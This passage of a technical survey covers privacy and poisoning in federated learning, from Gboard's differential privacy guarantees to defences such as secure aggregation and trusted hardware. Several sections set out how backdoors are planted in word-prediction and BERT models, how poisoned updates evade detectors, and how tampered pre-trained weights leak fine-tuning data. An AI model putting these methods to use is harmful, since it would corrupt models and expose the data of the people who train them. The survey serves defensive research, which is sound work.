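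Each phone clips its own update, and the server sums the clipped updates and adds noise. The standard way to get a low epsilon relies on choosing clients uniformly at random, which Google can't do because phones take part only when they are idle and charging. Google instead uses the DP-FTRL algorithm, which adds noise that is correlated between rounds and doesn't need random selection. DP-FTRL's guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part, so a timer on each phone keeps it from taking part again for two to six days.

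Seven models that re-rank candidate words during typing had an epsilon between 5.13 and 9.56, with a $\delta$ of one in ten billion. The Russian model had the lowest epsilon. It drew on an estimated 6.6 million phones, none of which took part more than three times. The model for Portugal had the highest, because it drew on only about 0.8 million phones and some took part seven times.

For next-word models, Xu, Zhang and colleagues give the guarantee in another unit, zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy), in which lower is also stronger. A zCDP of 0.89 corresponds to an epsilon of 9.01 here. In live tests, these models replaced neural models trained without differential privacy:

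| Next-word model | zCDP | Change in share of suggestions picked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 1.31 | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| US English, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | −0.30% | +0.15% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.45 | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| Indian English | 1.14 | +0.19% | +0.40% |

Privacy protections reduced these models' performance in daily use by almost nothing. This is partly because pre-training on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds, so the comparison may understate the effect of noise alone. The guarantee in the second row is stronger because that model trained for half as many rounds and each phone could join at most twice instead of seven times, not because of secure aggregation.

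The number of clients matters even more. On several keyboard tasks, training with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7 gave about the same accuracy as training with 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54. The larger group had 13 times as much noise in the sum, but the noise in the average was about $0.0011C$ in both cases. With ten hospitals and a multiplier of 7, the noise in the average would be $0.7C$, about 650 times as much.

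Noise also limits how good a model can become. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* analyses training with a fixed learning rate $\eta$, a clipping limit $C$ and a noise multiplier $z$. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, the final loss may stay above the best possible value by up to

$$\frac{\eta\, l\, C^2 z^2}{2c}$$

where $l$ and $c$ describe how strongly the loss curves. Doubling the noise quadruples this limit, and longer training doesn't remove the gap.

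The keyboard models' privacy guarantees cover each device rather than each person, so someone who types on two phones gets less protection. They leave out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning beforehand, and they hold only if the server follows the protocol. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which hid individual updates but made training notably slower. The server still received the exact sum of the updates before adding noise.

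### What does an epsilon of 9 guarantee?

An epsilon of 9 lets one phone's data change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 8,100, which is too much to rule out membership inference. It can still prevent an attacker from rebuilding a secret that is hard to guess. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows every training record except one. Let $\kappa$ be the best chance of guessing that record, to within a chosen error, without seeing the model. If $\delta$ is zero, the chance after seeing the model is at most

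$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

| Secret | Chance without the model | Limit at epsilon 1 | Limit at epsilon 5 | Limit at epsilon 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fact | 50% | None | None | None |
| Random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 81% |
| Random 16-digit number | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 4 quadrillion | 1 in 67 trillion | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

For a guarantee in zCDP with value $\rho$, there is a tighter limit, as long as $\rho$ is less than $\ln(1/\kappa)$:

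$$\gamma = e^{-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)} - \sqrt{\rho}\right)^2}$$

At a zCDP of 0.89, like that of several keyboard models, the limit for the PIN is 1.3% instead of 81%. A large epsilon can therefore protect a photograph or a long random number but offer little protection for a diagnosis that an attacker can already guess. Similarly, an attacker who has narrowed a patient's note down to two versions only has to choose between them, however long the note is.

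Balle and colleagues also trained a neural network to reconstruct a missing handwritten digit from a finished model's weights. Even a large epsilon stopped this attack with negligible loss of accuracy. At stronger privacy settings, the attack produced realistic but wrong digits. This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the attack also failed without any noise when the attacker didn't know the model's starting weights. A client that joins the first round of federated learning does know these weights.

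### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption can also hide updates from the server. Clients encrypt their updates, the server combines them without being able to read them, and someone with the key decrypts only the total:

$$\text{Enc}(u_1) \oplus \text{Enc}(u_2) = \text{Enc}(u_1 + u_2)$$

Here $\oplus$ is an operation on encrypted values that adds the underlying plaintexts. If only the clients hold the key, the server sees neither the updates nor the aggregate, so this hides more than secure aggregation does. It doesn't hide the decrypted total from the clients or limit what the finished model reveals.

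The protection then depends on who holds the decryption key. If all clients have the same key, a single client working with the server can expose everyone's updates. Threshold schemes reduce this risk by splitting the key, so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt anything. *A Unified Control Framework* states that encryption offers strong protection in theory but adds substantial computation and communication.

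### Trusted hardware

Trusted execution environments remove the need for clients to trust the operator to add noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier systems had to add excessive noise on each device or assume an honest service provider. A program inside trusted hardware can add noise to the total before the operator sees it, and the result is as accurate as when the server adds the noise.

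Outsiders can check which program is running, but that helps only if someone has read the program and confirmed that it works as intended. Clients also have to trust the chip maker, and any flaw in the chip may expose the data inside it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes this as shifting trust from the server operator to the hardware and code that others can audit.

Google used this approach for statistics before using it for training. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Google Research, 2025) describes a system, with public source code, that finds words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. A later system runs on processors with AMD's and Intel's protection technologies. According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), anyone outside Google can verify that all data stay inside such hardware and that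 every released result is differentially private.

That system helps developers learn how people use AI features. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that a language model inside the hardware processes the data to answer questions such as whether a user seems frustrated, and that the system releases only noisy totals. USENIX slides from 2026 give an epsilon of 1 per user for discovering labels, which is much stronger than the 2023 keyboard guarantees but covers a simpler task. The slides also show the hardware's limits. Google ran this work only on ordinary processors, with a four-billion-parameter model and around 100,000 inputs per batch. Speed and memory were significant obstacles for models with more than 20 billion parameters.

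In 2026, Google extended the approach to training. Daly and colleagues describe the new Gboard system as the first federated learning system with differential privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. Phones upload encrypted data in advance, so the server can decide when each contribution enters training without waiting for phones to become available. It can therefore choose a schedule that needs less noise to protect privacy. Daly and colleagues report that models train faster and are more accurate than in the older system, with smaller privacy budgets.

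*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines trusted hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol. If clients' values remain masked inside the hardware, an attacker who breaks into it may learn only their sums. Google presents this as a tool for analytics. Sums would not help the new Gboard system, because it trains directly on the records.

### Defences without a guarantee

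Many defences, including pruning (also called sparsification) and rounding, change a gradient just enough to defeat known attacks. Strong rounding stopped the matching attacks in Du and colleagues' tests. Another, Soteria, calculates which of a network's internal features reveal most about the input and hides the corresponding entries in the gradient of the last fully connected layer.

These methods preserve accuracy better than heavy noise, but an attacker can adapt. Soteria alters only one layer's gradient, so an attacker can ignore that layer and match the rest. That may be enough, because in GoogleNet, Du and colleagues recovered images better from the first block's gradient than from the whole gradient. A defence can also stop one attack but not another. In language models, the weakest noise that reduced DAGER's score to zero barely affected TIGER on single texts.

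*A Unified Control Framework* proposes NODE, a method that adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient. The altered gradient stays at a fixed angle to the true one, so it still points partly in a direction that improves the model. The paper reports that NODE substantially weakened five reconstruction attacks while keeping accuracy competitive. It also proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, any image whose gradient equals the altered gradient must differ from the original by at least a certain amount.

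This proof doesn't cover an attacker who knows about NODE and stops looking for an exact match. It also doesn't cover membership inference, for which the fixed cosine could be a serious weakness. Suppose the cosine is 0.1 and the batch holds a single record. A server that tests the right record will measure a cosine of 0.1. With an unrelated gradient in a model of 11 million weights, it would typically measure about 0.0003. A defence against reconstruction can therefore still let the server tell, almost without error, whether a record was in the batch.

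Many defences against membership inference try to reduce overfitting in the final model, but Bai and colleagues found that they don't stop attackers who follow a record's loss over many rounds. If only some clients use a defence, it can even make their records easier to pick out, because those records then behave differently from those of undefended clients.

Bai and colleagues' own method, CoFedMID, lets a group of clients, such as one person's devices or hospitals under common management, defend themselves together. In each round, every client trains on only some classes of its data, so each record is used less often, but the group still covers all classes. Clients also add noise that cancels within the group. In tests on three datasets, the method made seven attacks much less successful and reduced accuracy slightly. However, the noise hides only individual clients' updates and, as with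 secure aggregation, not their sum, so a server that knows who belongs to the group can remove the noise by adding up their updates.

### Defences by view

The table assumes each defence works as intended. "Limited" means that differential privacy bounds the leakage, but a large epsilon can make that bound weak.

| Defence | Single updates | Aggregates and intermediate models | Finished model | What clients must still trust |
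|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Hidden from the server | Exposed | Exposed | That the server sends everyone the same model and that fewer than $t$ clients help it |
| Noise from each client | Limited | Limited | Limited | Only their own software, but accuracy suffers most |
| Noise from the server | Exposed to the server | Exposed to the server, limited for others | Limited | The server |
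| Joint noise with secure aggregation | Hidden from the server | Limited | Limited | That enough other clients are honest |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hidden from the server | Hidden from the server, exposed to key holders | Exposed | Whoever holds the key |
| Trusted hardware without noise | Hidden from the operator | Hidden if they stay inside | Exposed | The chips and the published code |
| Trusted hardware with noise | Hidden from the operator | Hidden or limited | Limited | The chips and the published code |
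| Pruning, rounding, Soteria or NODE | Harder to invert, no guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | That attackers don't adapt |
| CoFedMID | Harder to test for membership, no guarantee | Less memorisation, no guarantee | Less memorisation, no guarantee | The other members of the group |

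## How do confidentiality and integrity attacks interact?

Integrity attacks change what a model learns, while confidentiality attacks reveal information about its training data. An attacker who can tamper with training can often increase the leakage. Hiding updates from the server protects confidentiality but makes tampering harder to detect, while clipping updates and adding noise help against both kinds of attack.

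*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on predictive models by whether the attacker aims to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Its privacy category includes confidentiality and covers reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction.

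For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks, but not under privacy, which covers only leaks from deployed models. An attack in which a client poisons training to learn about another client's data therefore has no obvious place in their classification, although they mention that poisoning can help property inference. For generative AI, they also list backdoor poisoning under privacy.

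Leaks can also help integrity attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who has extracted a model can launch stronger attacks that require knowledge of its weights, such as altering inputs so that the model misclassifies them. In horizontal federated learning, every client already has the weights, so a malicious client doesn't need to extract the model first.

### Poisoning and backdoors

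A client can corrupt its training records (data poisoning) or corrupt its update directly (model poisoning). Either method can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer for certain inputs and behave normally otherwise.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one client can plant a backdoor in a single round. Suppose the server adds each client's update $u_k$ to the model with a weight of $\alpha$:

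$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha \sum_k u_k$$

Late in training, the honest clients' updates nearly cancel out. An attacker who wants the next model to be $w^*$ can therefore send

$$u = \frac{w^* - w_t}{\alpha}$$

In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1/100, so the attacker multiplied its change by 100. One backdoor made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Another made a word-prediction model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". After a single malicious update, the backdoors worked almost every time, and accuracy on the main task didn't drop.

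The backdoors faded as honest clients continued training, though those planted late lasted longer. With repeated attacks, 8 of 80,000 clients were enough to reach 50% average accuracy on a word-prediction backdoor. Data poisoning required far more clients, but the paper gives the number as both 400 and 2.5% of all clients, which would be 2,000. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing the model in one step as effective but less realistic in practice, and notes that a lone client's backdoor may gradually disappear.

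Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, studied untargeted poisoning, which tries to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. They point out that leading attacks assume control of up to 25% of clients. For Gboard, that would mean about 250 million phones. They tested much smaller shares against a server that simply averages the updates:

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
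|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but through model poisoning, one client in 10,000 could cut accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points on two of the three tasks. Simply limiting the length of each update protected the model as well as more complex filters did. With such defences, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings when 1% of clients were malicious.

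Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in small federations of organisations. They argue that model poisoning is unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Their results don't cover backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy unchanged.

### Mislabelled copies make a record easier to detect

A malicious server and the client in Hitaj and colleagues' attack both tamper with training to learn more about other people's data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can do this just by adding a few records to the data before training and querying the finished model afterwards.

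A simple example is a classifier that gives each input the majority label of its three nearest training records. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph, correctly labelled "cat", is in the training data. The attacker adds one copy labelled "cat", another labelled "dog", and a slightly altered copy labelled "dog", then asks the trained classifier to label the photograph. If the original is in the data, the three nearest records are the original and its two exact copies, so the classifier answers "cat". Otherwise, the three nearest are the attacker's own records, and it answers "dog".

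For neural networks, the attacker adds several copies of the target record to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, so the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier that strongly affects the model. In one example, models trained on a picture of a ship were 99.99% to 100% confident in the correct label, and models that hadn't seen it were 99.98% to 100% confident. With 16 mislabelled copies added, confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% for models trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% for those that weren't. Confidence above 2.4% therefore indicated that the original was in the training data.

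Adding correctly labelled copies would have the opposite effect, because the model would be confident whether or not the original was present. Giving each copy a different wrong label also made the attack less effective than it was without poisoning.

The table shows the share of members that attackers found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. All rows except the fourth use LiRA, the attack that compares a model's answer with those of shadow models.

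| Test | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight copies per target | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% |
| The 5% of CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to detect, four copies | 0.1% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, one confidence threshold and no shadow models, 16 copies | 0.1% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker mislabels half of all the training data | 9% | 16% |

Membership inference normally puts unusual records at greatest risk, but the third row shows that poisoning can expose ordinary ones too. Poisoning also helped attackers extract text. With 64 poisoned sentences in the training data, an attacker needed a median of 230 guesses to find a secret six-digit number, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

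These tests pooled all the data instead of training in federated rounds. The last row resembles a federation of two hospitals, where one supplies half the data. In a large federation, averaging would dilute the effect of a few poisoned records at one client. However, in *Find a Scapegoat*, which did use federated learning, poisoning made membership inference much more accurate.

Cryptography that protects the training process doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attacker can follow the protocol exactly, because it only needs to choose its own data.

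### Poisoning can reveal the make-up of a dataset

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) used poisoned records to find out how common a property was in other parties' data. In the basic version, the attacker adds records that have the property and labels all of them 1. These records change a prediction only if there are too few honest records with the property to outweigh them.

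Suppose the training data contain 900 honest records and 100 poisoned ones. Consider a kind of record with the property for which the correct label is 1 only 10% of the time:

| Share of honest records with the property | Honest records with the property | Share labelled 1 after poisoning | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | (100 + 4.5) / 145 = 72% | 1 |
| 15% | 135 | (100 + 13.5) / 235 = 48% | 0 |

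The attacker can therefore use the predicted label, without a confidence score, to tell the two datasets apart. Real models are less exact, so Chase and colleagues queried each target model with 500 or 1,000 borderline records. They also trained hundreds of shadow models to learn which answers were informative.

They tested models that predicted income from census records and models that detected spam in Enron emails. The attacker had to decide which of two shares was correct, such as 40% or 60% women, 10% or 25% Black people, or 5% or 10% of emails with negative sentiment. When 9% to 10% of the training data were poisoned, the attacker was right more than 90% of the time in every test, compared with 50% for guessing.

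The attack even worked for a random feature with no connection to the model's task. An earlier method that used the model's weights without poisoning was barely better than guessing on this feature. Most tests used logistic regression and only 1,000 or 2,000 training records, so they are weaker evidence about large networks. *SNAP* (2022) reports an attack that succeeds more than 90% of the time with little poisoning and runs 56.5 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack can also estimate the exact share of records with a property.

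One of ten similar hospitals could supply 10% of the training data by itself, but a single phone among thousands couldn't. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that found differential privacy ineffective against property inference.

### Pre-trained models that store fine-tuning data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before training begins. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) altered pre-trained models so that fine-tuning wrote individual records into their weights. The attacker needs to see only the finished model, not any updates.

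The attack uses the same ratio as the exact attacks on gradients. The attacker sets up a neuron that fires for very few records. When a record $x$ activates it, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights and bias to

$$w' = w - \eta c\,x, \qquad b' = b - \eta c$$

where $c$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. The attacker made the original model, so it knows $w$ and $b$ and can compute

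$$\frac{w' - w}{b' - b} = x$$

Later training steps would normally overwrite the record. To prevent this, the attacker connects the neuron to the output so strongly that $c$ is very large. If $c$ is also positive, the first step lowers the neuron's weights and bias so far that it never fires again, and the record stays in the weights until training ends. This fails if the model classifies the record correctly, which occurs with a probability of about one divided by the number of classes.

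Feng and Tramèr built such traps into a vision transformer and BERT, and recovered dozens of fine-tuning records across several tasks. The recovered images were grey but recognisable, and some of the recovered sentences were almost perfect. Traps that don't close can ruin a transformer, and the published results include only training runs that left the model useful.

They also designed a trap that reveals with certainty whether one chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. When the trap was used against models trained with differential privacy, it leaked almost as much as the theory allows, even though the attacker could only query the final model. Attacks on a finished model usually leak much less than that limit, which is one reason developers accept a large epsilon, but a tampered starting model can remove this safety margin.

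These experiments didn't use federated learning. A federation that starts from a downloaded model faces a similar risk, but several clients might trigger the same trap in one round, and it would then store a mixture of their records. Feng and Tramèr also left LoRA to future work. MineGrad has since shown that a malicious server can plant weights that expose the text of LoRA clients, but that server also sees the clients' gradients.

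Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes an attack that poisons pre-trained image and language models to make membership inference more precise. It recommends that publishers provide checksums, short codes that reveal whether a copy of a file has been altered. Checksums can't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

### Secure aggregation hides poisoned updates

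Many defences against poisoning look for unusual updates, which the server can't do if secure aggregation shows it only the sum of all updates. One such defence, the trimmed mean, discards the largest and smallest values for each weight before averaging. If four clients send 1, 2, 3 and 100 for a weight, the plain average is 26.5, but the trimmed mean is 2.5. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of 106, so it can't tell that one value was extreme or who sent it.

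A server that filters updates this way has to receive them in the clear, which exposes clients to all the attacks on single updates. Some filters create further leaks. Krum, for example, picks the client's model closest to the others and makes it the next shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that everyone who receives this model can study that client's contribution.

Giving up secrecy also doesn't guarantee that the server will catch a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained malicious models both to contain a backdoor and to look normal to the server's detector, and these models evaded several plausible detectors. Honest clients' updates vary widely because their data differ, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. The Krum aggregation rule even made the attack easier, because the attacker only had to submit a model close to the current one. Using the median instead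 of the average lowered a word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%, even without an attack.

Trusted hardware could in principle avoid this conflict by running a published program that inspects the updates and releases only the filtered result. Clients would still have to trust the hardware with their individual updates.

### Proofs about hidden updates

Cryptographic proofs offer another way to combine secrecy with checks. In a common design, the client:

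1. Locks its update in a commitment, a value that hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. Attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update satisfies a public rule but reveals nothing else about it.
3. Takes part in secure aggregation, with a further check that it uses the update it committed to.

The server rejects clients whose proofs fail. A typical rule is that an update $u$ must not be longer than a limit $C$:

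$$\|u\| \le C$$

If the server averages 100 updates, this rule lets one client move the average by at most $C/100$. An attacker can no longer multiply its update by 100 to offset the averaging. Systems such as RoFL and ACORN check limits of this kind. EIFFeL also supports other public rules, such as a minimum similarity to a reference update.

With the proofs, secure aggregation requires more computation and communication. A proof about an update's length must cover every entry, so the work grows with the size of the model. This is a greater burden for phones than for hospitals with their own servers.

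A valid proof shows that the update meets the rule, but not that the client trained honestly on real data. A client with mislabelled copies of a target record can compute its update correctly and stay within the length limit. Attackers can also spread a backdoor over many clients or rounds. Evidence from Shejwalkar and colleagues suggests that a length limit is enough against untargeted poisoning by a small share of clients, but it doesn't establish whether the limit is enough against backdoors. The proofs also don't reduce what the sum or the finished model reveals.

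### How far clipping and noise help against both

Clipping limits how far one client can move the model, and therefore how clearly the model reflects that client's data. Noise can obscure both honest and malicious clients' contributions.

Differential privacy limits backdoors as well as leakage if it protects whole clients and applies to malicious clients too. Ignoring $\delta$, one attacker can then increase the probability that the model contains a given backdoor by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $k$ attackers working together can increase it by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

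Suppose a backdoor would appear by chance with a probability of 0.1%. With an epsilon of 1, one attacker can raise this to at most 0.27%, but five can raise it to as much as 15%. With an epsilon of 9, the guarantee sets no useful limit even for one attacker. Google's older keyboard models had epsilons of about this size, so their formal guarantees provide little assurance against backdoors.

An honest client can protect its own data by clipping its update, as phones did in those keyboard models. To protect the model, the system must ensure that malicious clients' updates are clipped too. A server that sees individual updates can enforce this itself, but under secure aggregation it needs proofs or trusted hardware.

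Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise with 1,000 clients per round. Attackers who controlled 50 of them kept their updates within the clipping limit, and some backdoors still worked well. Clipping hindered the attack more than noise did, but settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues also conclude that clipping and differential privacy can reduce but not fully prevent model poisoning, and usually lower accuracy. An attacker would have difficulty controlling 5% of a round in a federation of millions of phones, but a single malicious member of a ten-hospital federation makes up 10% of it.

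Tramèr and colleagues also weakened the mislabelling attack by capping the loss that any one record could contribute. A moderate cap made this targeted attack much less effective, and using more than one mislabelled copy then reduced its success further. Ordinary membership inference still worked, as did the version of the attack that poisons half the data. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference nearly to chance, but poisoning could still triple its success. The stricter cap also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

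Few studies test both kinds of attack in one federated system. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) states that only one of 16 surveys attempts to cover both privacy and security. That count seems too low, because the paper's table lists at least four earlier surveys as covering attacks and defences of both kinds.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, examine gradient inversion and targeted poisoning separately, rather than an attacker who combines them. They find that constant noise has drawbacks against both attacks, and report that adjusting the noise during training better balances privacy, resistance to poisoning and accuracy.

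The best time to add noise may differ for gradient inversion and backdoors. Wei and colleagues found that gradients from early rounds reveal the most about training records, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors last longest when attackers plant them late. A schedule that starts with strong noise and steadily reduces it could therefore protect clients' records from gradient inversion but leave the model exposed to the most durable backdoors.
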